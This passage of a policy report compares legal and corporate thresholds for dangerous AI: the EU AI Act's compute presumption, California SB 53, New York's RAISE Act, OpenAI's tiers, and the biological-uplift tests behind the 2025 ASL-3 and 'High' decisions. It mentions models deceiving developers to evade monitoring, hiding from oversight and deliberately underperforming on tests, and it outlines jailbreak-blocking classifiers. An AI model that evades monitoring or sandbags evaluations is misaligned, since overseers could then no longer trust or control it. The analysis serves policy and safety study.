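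A bill can avoid most of this by defining its own terms, as the Sanders–Casar bill does, because a statutory definition overrides what agencies call the technology elsewhere. The word would still have two official meanings. An agency report on "Super Intelligence in hospitals" could describe nurse-scheduling software, while a prosecutor could use almost the same word for a system that could disempower humanity.

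### Which models the Accord covers

On the day of the September order, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Accord applies to companies "training and deploying frontier models," according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. That covers only part of what the government now calls Super Intelligence, so the administration needed a second, narrower term when it attached safety commitments to its new name.

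Mascellino's account of the two-page text includes no definition of "frontier," whether by test score, compute or comparison with other models. The Center for American Progress uses the word for general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones, and notes that this standard changes as models improve. The signatories may mean something similar, but the reported terms don't commit them to that definition.

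For the models it does cover, the Accord goes further in some ways than the June order. The companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training as well as deployment, and watch for biological and chemical risks in addition to cyber ones. They should also make sure their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results. The reported terms don't exclude open models.

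None of this is legally binding, though Trump called the Accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The lack of a definition matters more when companies police themselves, because each can decide which of its models are "frontier." The outside auditor reportedly assesses whether the controls work, so it might never look at a dangerous model that a company did not classify as frontier.

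## Compute and revenue thresholds in California, New York and the European Union

The White House Accord leaves each company to decide which of its models are "frontier." The European Union, California and New York instead use training compute thresholds to determine which models their laws cover, and the two states also consider the developer's revenue. None of these laws defines superhuman AI or compares a model's overall ability with a person's, and they leave much of the definition of dangerous abilities to the companies.

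### High-impact capabilities in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk." A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities," which Article 3 of the Act defines as capabilities at least equal to those of "the most advanced general-purpose AI models."

This definition compares AI models with one another, so the standard rises whenever the best models improve. It doesn't require agreement on what human-level ability means, an advantage given the trouble OpenAI and Microsoft had with "AGI." But it has the same flaw as the "state-of-the-art" wording in the White House framework, because a model can fall behind the leaders without becoming less dangerous.

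It would also be hard to apply directly, since officials would have to test each new model against the best existing ones. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Act therefore presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities unless someone proves otherwise. That figure was still in the Act's text on July 27, 2026.

A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities don't pose a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge, which summarizes the European Commission's guidelines. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria listed by artificialintelligenceact.eu include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data,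 and the kinds of input and output a model handles. The Commission's *Recital 111* adds the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. A fairly small model could therefore qualify because millions of people use it.

Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, test them against simulated attacks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft and misuse, as The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) explains. Most of the relevant companies have signed a voluntary Code of Practice that describes how to meet these duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to comply with the Code, covers four systemic risks:

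- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model

The duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information and access to a model, require a developer to reduce risks, and in serious cases ask for the model to be withdrawn. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have a transitional period.

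Enforcement will probably start gently. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the preferred first step. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act can cover models a company keeps for its own use, so the unit may have to evaluate unreleased models too.

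### California's two thresholds

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Alston & Bird. It covers "frontier models," which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law.

Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model at release, including its intended uses, and must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

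A developer whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has additional duties. It must publish and follow a frontier safety framework, summarize its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

The framework has to address "catastrophic risk," which the law defines by its consequences. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A frontier model would have to contribute materially to that harm in one of three ways:

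- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user

The definition doesn't count a fall in a company's share price as property damage, and it excludes the risk from information that people could easily find elsewhere.

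This definition is close to a risk threshold, but it lacks a probability. The risk must be "foreseeable and material," but the law sets no minimum probability for a material risk, such as one in a hundred or one in a million. The definition also doesn't affect which models the law covers. A model that could help terrorists kill thousands of people would fall outside the frontier rules if its developer had used 5 × 10^25 operations to train it. The legislators acknowledged this limit in their findings, where they wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that California may then need another law.

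For models above the compute threshold, SB 53 lets each large developer set its own capability thresholds. The developer must publish a framework describing how it defines and tests them and what it does when a model reaches one. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework, but the law sets no minimum standard for the thresholds. A company that promises to pause at a certain level therefore takes on a legal risk that a company with vaguer promises avoids, which gives developers a reason to be vague. Public criticism may discourage this, since anyone can read the frameworks.

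The revenue threshold also creates a gap, because revenue is a decent measure of whether a company can afford the compliance paperwork but a poor guide to what its models can do. Suppose a startup raises $5 billion from investors and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations before it has sold anything. It would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so the law would not require it to have a safety framework. The law's civil penalties for missing documents and unreported incidents also apply only to large developers.

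### New York's amended law

The original version of New York's RAISE Act handled that startup better. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, it defined a large developer as a company that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models. It also covered some smaller models with capabilities similar to a frontier model's, if their training compute cost more than $5 million.

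Amendments signed by Governor Kathy Hochul on March 27, 2026 removed both provisions. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the new text, copies California's 10^26 and $500 million thresholds and its definition of catastrophic risk. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendments also cut the maximum fines by 90%, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

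New York is stricter than California in other respects. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when they have good reason to believe that an incident has occurred, so they can't delay the deadline with a long investigation. Large developers must also file a statement naming their owners and contacts before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. They pay for a new office in the Department of Financial Services that oversees the law. The office can write rules, a power that California's agency largely lacks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

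| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold for the fullest duties | None | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year |
| Main duties above the thresholds | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | As in California, plus a disclosure statement |
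| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Status in December 2026 | In force, with Commission enforcement since August 2 | In force since January 1 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. An executive order by President Trump directs agencies to challenge state AI laws, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls the California and New York laws potential "prime targets."

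### How to calculate training compute

Developers can estimate the compute for a model's main training run with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or parts of words it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. It performs about four more per parameter to work out how the parameters should change.

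Take a model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) and 20 trillion training tokens (2 × 10^13):

6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Training compute of 1.2 × 10^25 operations is 20% above the EU threshold and about one-eighth of California's. The developer would have to assess the model for systemic risk in Europe, but California's frontier rules would not cover it. To reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations with the same number of parameters, the developer would need about 167 trillion training tokens.

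SB 53 also counts the operations used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good answers. A model can therefore cross California's threshold of 10^26 operations without getting larger or training on more text. If a developer has already used 1.2 × 10^25 operations and uses another 9 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total becomes 1.02 × 10^26 and the model crosses the threshold. If the developer uses only 8.7 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 9.9 × 10^25 and the frontier rules don't apply. The two versions would probably be almost equally capable.

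### What training compute misses

Developers can make a small model much more capable by distillation, which means training it on a larger model's outputs. Training a model with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of ordinary text takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters then generates 100 billion tokens of worked solutions as further training data. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so this adds 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Training the small model on the solutions adds only about 10^22 FLOP. The total is roughly 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, one-seventh of the EU threshold, even if the small model acquires some of the larger one's most dangerous skills.

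Recital 111 counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, so the EU would include the 2 × 10^23 operations. But the recital doesn't mention the far greater compute used to train the larger model. SB 53 doesn't mention either kind of compute. New York's original provision on smaller models could have covered this case, so its removal is a loss.

Training compute also leaves out what happens when people use a model. A model can reason for longer before it answers, or a user can run it many times and keep the best result, and neither changes its training compute. Suppose a model finds a way into a computer system in 1% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. An attacker can easily tell which attempt worked, so an unreliable model run hundreds of times is nearly as useful to them as a reliable one.

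Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability, so a fixed threshold weakens every year. If the compute needed fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 in 2026. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and describes both models as close to the frontier in 2025. Both are below the EU threshold. GPT-4, a weaker model from 2023, is above it by Epoch AI's estimate.

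### Why lawmakers use compute anyway

The best argument for a compute threshold is that it can be applied before a model is finished. A developer can't test a model's abilities until the model exists, but it has to reserve chips and plan its budget before training begins. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces this reasoning from the AI Act. A developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it, so officials can hear about a model while it is still in training.

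Another advantage of compute is that a model can't reduce the number of operations used to train it, whereas it may deliberately do badly on a hacking test. A dishonest developer could still misreport the total. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The department must consider how soon developers can tell that the law covers them, how simple the calculation is and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute meets the first two criteria very well but is harder for outsiders to verify, because the developer holds the best records.

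Using compute only as a first filter, as Koessler and colleagues advise, answers many of the objections. A false alarm does little harm if it leads to an evaluation that clears the model. A miss is more serious because no evaluation follows. In the EU, the Commission can correct a miss by designating a model that falls below the compute threshold. California has no equivalent, and its Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. New York's new office can write rules to carry out the law, but an agency with that power usually can't change a threshold set in the statute.

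A compute threshold needs updating even when it serves only as a first filter. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update. The Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), but by April the Commission had not committed to changing it.

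The 10^25 FLOP threshold is now too low for the Act's own definition, because a model trained with that much compute no longer matches the most advanced ones. It is also too high to catch a distilled or unusually efficient model with dangerous skills. Raising it to 10^26 would spare many ordinary models but miss more of the dangerous small ones. The Commission could raise it safely only if it also designated small models much more often, which would be a lot of work for 36 people.

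Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest measuring ability directly with a set of benchmarks. A group of experts would oversee the choice of tests, and the EU would update the method every six months. The proposal also includes measures to stop companies from deliberately underperforming. Benchmarks fit the Act's definition much better than a fixed compute threshold does, but their results would arrive later than a compute estimate, so the EU could sensibly use both.

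### How OpenAI turns the laws into tiers

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28, 2026. It serves as the company's safety framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework that the EU's Code of Practice requires. It applies to any model that either law covers, so the legal thresholds determine which models OpenAI assesses under it.

OpenAI then assigns abilities to three tiers. Tier 1 covers models that add little to what people can already do, or that still fall short of experts. The higher tiers are as follows:

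| Risk | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Gives small groups substantial help, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Helps people with basic training create known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help |
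| Loss of control | Has about the impact of a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection | Beats the most expert humans at most complex projects and can hide from monitoring while working alone for long periods |
| Harmful manipulation | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

OpenAI's highest loss-of-control tier compares AI with people, which the laws avoid doing. "Most complex projects" raises the same questions as "most domains" in the Sanders–Casar bill, including who would choose the projects. But OpenAI describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, and no one faces prison if it misinterprets them. For manipulation, OpenAI prefers to monitor how people use its models after release, because it thinks tests before release reveal less about influence campaigns.

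OpenAI considers a model's tier together with the safeguards already in place and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, rather than attaching a fixed safeguard to each tier. If the risk is too high, OpenAI withholds the model until it has reduced the risk. The framework gives no number for acceptable risk, but it includes a margin of safety, since OpenAI says it has applied the "cannot rule out" standard. OpenAI also treats a test result as a lower bound on a model's ability, because users may later find ways to get more out of the model.

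OpenAI's tiers do not follow the law exactly. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, while OpenAI's example mentions only deaths, with the same threshold. A chemical attack that seriously injured 60 people and killed no one would meet California's definition but not OpenAI's example. OpenAI introduces the figure with the word "including," so it may count such an attack anyway.

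It matters more which document contains the promises. OpenAI (2026) calls its older *Preparedness Framework* "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. That framework doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds, and it includes a promise to pause development at the Critical level. But OpenAI named the new document, which has no such promise, as its framework under SB 53. California can fine OpenAI for violating the new document. To punish a breach of the older promise, the state would probably have to show that OpenAI had made a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, which is harder to prove.

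### A treaty with much lower limits

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, propose a treaty to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, but their main restrictions depend on compute. The United States and China would lead a coalition to enforce these restrictions worldwide.

| Training compute | Rule |
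|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP or less | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring by the coalition |
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |

The model in the calculation above, at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, would exceed the limit by a factor of twelve. Developers also could not repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B, although people could keep using existing models.

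Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. They think humanity could go extinct if the limits are too high, so they accept restricting many safe models, and losing the benefits of those models, to avoid allowing one dangerous model. They also expect algorithms to keep improving, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP when the treaty takes effect could be much more capable than one trained with the same compute in 2025.

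Inspectors could enforce these limits more easily than a treaty that banned "superintelligence" in words. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, and few companies can make them. The coalition would track new chips, locate existing ones and prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top low-precision speed, they perform roughly 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, so they would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. A small group could therefore break the approval rule in secret fairly easily, but a prohibited training run would take years or require many hidden chips.

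The case for such low limits depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10%, a figure Scher and colleagues use, could reasonably give up a lot of medical and scientific progress to avoid it, while someone who thinks the danger is remote would see the limits as a ban on ordinary products. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would sacrifice benefits, impose costs on industry and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They also acknowledge that governments lack the political will to adopt it.

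Even then, compute limits would not be enough, because researchers could keep finding ways to train more capable models below them. The treaty would therefore also ban research that advances AI toward superintelligence or makes the limits harder to verify. Inspectors would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the ban. This would be the hardest part of the treaty to police, because a new algorithm can fit in a short file and, unlike a data center, has no power supply visible by satellite.

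## Biological-weapons thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI

Training compute is a poor guide to whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, so Anthropic and OpenAI test for that ability directly. In 2025 their biological thresholds became the first domain-specific definitions to trigger major safeguards. Each company acted because it could no longer be confident that its model was below the threshold, though neither had shown that its model had reached it.

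### Help compared with what?

In May 2025 Anthropic's threshold covered models that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An undergraduate degree in science or engineering would count as a basic technical background. Anthropic compared that help with what people could achieve using the tools available in 2023.

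OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of biological capability, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and OpenAI compares the model's help with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to the right equipment, it can produce a biological threat from start to finish without human help.

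A model doesn't have to be superhuman to cross these thresholds. The novice thresholds measure uplift, which is how much a system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools they already had. Suppose a science graduate has a 1% chance of success alone and a 5% chance with a model, while an experienced virologist has a 50% chance. The model makes the graduate five times as likely to succeed, even though it is far from replacing the virologist. A model could also know more virology than any living person and stay below the threshold because novices couldn't turn its answers into laboratory work.

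The fixed baseline matters because models improve in small steps. If each of three successive models makes a novice 1.5 times as likely to succeed as the previous one did, none looks alarming compared with its predecessor. But the third makes the novice about 3.4 times as likely to succeed as the tools that existed before all three did.

Some developers use a more recent baseline. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested whether Beam gave a novice more help with planning than Kimi K3, another AI model. This is a reasonable way to estimate how much danger one more release adds, but it can't detect danger that Kimi K3 had already created. The trial was also small, covered one pathogen and produced no statistically significant result.

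### The "cannot rule out" standard

When it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic explained that its 2025 policy required stronger protections if a model had reached a threshold, or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below one. The company used two kinds of test. A model that does badly on a "rule-out" test is below the threshold. A "rule-in" test is harder, and a model that does well on it has probably crossed the threshold. Rule-in tests are slow and difficult to run because they usually require trials with people, so Anthropic mostly relied on rule-out tests. A model that did too well to be ruled out got the safeguards even if it hadn't been ruled in.

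Anthropic had prepared for this result. It judged that an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold to need only ordinary protections, but it expected later models to come close. So it decided to build the stronger AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for its next leading model whether or not the tests required them. Having the safeguards ready also reduced its incentive to find that the model was below the threshold.

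### What the tests of Claude Opus 4 found

In the most direct test, participants in groups of eight to ten had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Graders from the consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans.

The internet group averaged 25% and the Claude Opus 4 group averaged 63%, which is 2.53 times as high. The uplift from Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, was 1.70 times. Every participant made at least one critical error.

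Anthropic had decided that uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable and that uplift of five times or more would add significant risk. Claude Opus 4 was below the 2.8 threshold, but too close to it for the company to rule out the need for ASL-3. That caution was justified because the groups were so small. If the internet group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the uplift would have been 2.86 times, which is above the threshold.

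No model could have reached the upper limit, because five times the internet group's score would have been 125%. With that control group, the ratio could only help rule models out.

Other tests gave mixed results, as the Anthropic figures show:

| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with novices | Acceptable at 2.8 times or less; significant added risk at 5 times or more | 2.53 times |
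| Two long virology tasks performed by the model | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 83% and 72% |
| Specialized virology questions | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above it |
| Questions about biological weapons | At least as good as experts on 27 of 33 | Better on 17 of 33 |
| Four sets of questions on laboratory research | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

The model scored above the rule-in limit on one virology test but slightly worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on weapons questions. The specialized virology questions could not show whether it needed stronger protections, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also beaten the experts and Anthropic had still judged it safe enough for ordinary protections. Anthropic made the final decision by weighing all the results together, and a different company could reasonably have decided otherwise.

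### The ASL-3 protections

Most of the new protections against misuse aim to stop "universal jailbreaks," ways of writing requests that reliably get around a model's safeguards. Separate AI models called classifiers read users' messages and Claude's responses, and block a narrow range of harmful information in real time. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the classifiers initially covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also pays researchers who report jailbreaks, checks conversations afterwards and exempts some vetted organizations from the classifiers. It doesn't try to block single, commonly available facts, because its experts thought the main danger came from long, repeated assistance.

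More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights, including a requirement that two people authorize access and a limit on how fast data can leave the company's systems. If the weights took up one terabyte, a thief could copy them in about 17 minutes at one gigabyte per second, but would need about 28 hours at a hundredth of that speed, which would give staff much more time to notice.

ASL-3 security is meant to stop sophisticated criminals and other non-state groups rather than governments. In the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers, according to the company's version history (Anthropic, 2026). The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, so the change made the standard easier to meet.

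### ChatGPT agent reaches High

OpenAI followed in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, as High in biology. It acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. But OpenAI's earlier models were "on the cusp" of High, and the company reasoned that several small improvements could together take a model across the threshold.

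The new model was clearly better than its predecessors on only some tests. It scored no higher than earlier models on 350 virology troubleshooting questions, where even the much older GPT-4o beat the average human score of 40%. On 108 questions about fixing laboratory procedures, it did better than earlier models but scored below the median of 19 PhD scientists. Its main advantage was in finding and combining information. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, gave it ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature, and it answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model had averaged 1.5.

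Seven outside experts also spent three to five hours each with a version of the model without safeguards. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. Less experienced users would still need practical skills, and some of the model's mistakes could have made even semi-experienced people lose months of work.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added two layers of monitoring. The first flags conversations about biology, and the second checks whether an answer is safe to show. The company also bans users who seek help with biological weapons and may report extreme cases to the police.

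Published test results give a rough estimate of how well these layers work together. The model alone responded safely to 87.9% of difficult prompts from expert testers, so 12.1% got an unsafe answer. The first monitor caught 96% of biology content and the second caught 83.8% of dangerous content in a hard test set, or about 80% for the two together. If the layers failed independently, roughly 2.4% of the difficult prompts would produce a dangerous answer that reached the user. The true figure could be considerably higher, because the tests used different prompts and a trick that fools one layer may fool the next. However, OpenAI expects an attacker to need weeks or months of probing, which would give the company time to find and ban the account.

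These safeguards also cause false alarms. In the hard test set, about 35% of the content that the second monitor flagged was acceptable.

### The thresholds in 2026

Anthropic's July 2026 policy has separate thresholds for known and new weapons. The threshold for known weapons still covers significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. It now mentions only chemical and biological weapons, and these must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages." Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that reach this threshold.

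The threshold for new weapons depends on whether a model can replace scarce human experts. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top universities. A model reaches the threshold if this team could use it to develop and deploy a new weapon without the world-leading specialist they would otherwise need, one of perhaps a few hundred. The weapon must be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. This threshold is closer to a comparison with human ability than the novice threshold is, but a model can meet it by doing the specialist's part of this work, without being better than the specialist or good at anything else.

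For new weapons, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and to advise governments on early detection. The threshold concerns well-resourced attackers, but only Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry include safeguards that such attackers would be unlikely to overcome.

By 2026, leading models commonly met or exceeded the novice thresholds. OpenAI had treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High in biology, and in August 2026 it did the same for updated versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, lists the known-weapons threshold as "likely crossed." For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed it.

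### Can novices use AI in a real laboratory?

In early 2025, o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But METR (2026) explains that it was still unclear whether novices could use such a model to do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested this with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models included Claude Opus 4 and ran without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

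Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group made more partial progress. On 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people succeeded in the AI group than in the internet group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

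This result doesn't show that AI was useless, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Given how few people in the internet group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Parry, Williams and colleagues had surveyed 77 forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about the trial for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The forecasts, which Hong and colleagues report as 27% with AI and 12% without, were also far too high.

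Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made a person 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The whole range is below Anthropic's acceptable limit of 2.8, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the estimate is for a single task and small gains at each step can compound. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of three independent steps, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by almost 2.9. Hong and colleagues' own estimate for the three central tasks was much lower, at 1.32 times.

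AI made a much larger difference to work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices difficult questions and programming tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score.

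| Study | Participants | Work | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's planning trial | 8 to 10 per group | Written plan | Average score of 63% | Average score of 25% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Computer-based biology tasks | 4.16 times as accurate | Baseline |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Laboratory work | 5.2% completed the central tasks | 6.6% completed the central tasks |

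### Why AI helped less in the laboratory

One explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing a task or watching others do it. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. If tacit knowledge is the main barrier, improving a model's written answers won't help novices much more.

Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) studied the participants' conversations with AI and found that the models were often wrong. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, which would remove at least this part of the barrier, so the trial is weaker evidence about current models.

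Novices may also be bad at using AI. Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often did better than novices using the same kinds of models. But in the laboratory trial, people who used AI more were not significantly more likely to grow cells successfully, so more practice with chatbots might not have been enough.

### Precaution or a false alarm?

Critics of the 2025 decisions can argue that written tests triggered safeguards for a danger that requires physical work. Three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) questioned whether the tests measured a real ability to develop weapons. The laboratory trial later gave this concern much more support. Participants with access to AI models, including Claude Opus 4 without its filters, finished no more often than those without access.

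Supporters of precaution can accept all of this. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), a paper by scientists at SecureBio, argues that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers little protection. SecureBio also wrote several of the tests that Anthropic and OpenAI use, so it isn't neutral in disputes about their value. But the argument for precaution doesn't depend on the tests being very accurate.

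Suppose filters cost a company $50 million a year, including business lost when they block harmless questions, and an unprotected model past the threshold would add a one-in-10,000 chance per year of a pandemic that costs $10 trillion. The expected damage from such a model would be $1 billion a year, so fully effective filters would be worth their cost if there were more than a 5% chance that the model had crossed the threshold. These numbers are invented, but they show why a company can reasonably add filters even if it thinks its model is probably below the threshold.

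The same numbers wouldn't justify halting development at a cost of $10 billion a year, even if the company were certain that the model had crossed the threshold. "Cannot rule out" is a good standard for requiring fairly cheap safeguards, but it is much more questionable when the safeguards are expensive. This matters for OpenAI because it later applied the standard to its Critical level for cybersecurity.

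On this reasoning, both companies were right to add safeguards in 2025, even if Claude Opus 4 turns out not to have needed them. But neither decision proves that AI could already help a novice make a biological weapon.

The larger weakness may be the focus on novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. In September 2026 Anthropic described five concerning cases in which scientists used Claude for biology research (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). A trained biologist who uses AI to make a known weapon faster fits neither OpenAI's High level, which is about novices, nor its Critical level, which requires a new threat or a model that works without human help. OpenAI noticed this gap before it released ChatGPT agent and designed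 its safeguards to cover such users, but the definition still leaves them out.

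## The Critical cybersecurity threshold and GPT-6 Astra

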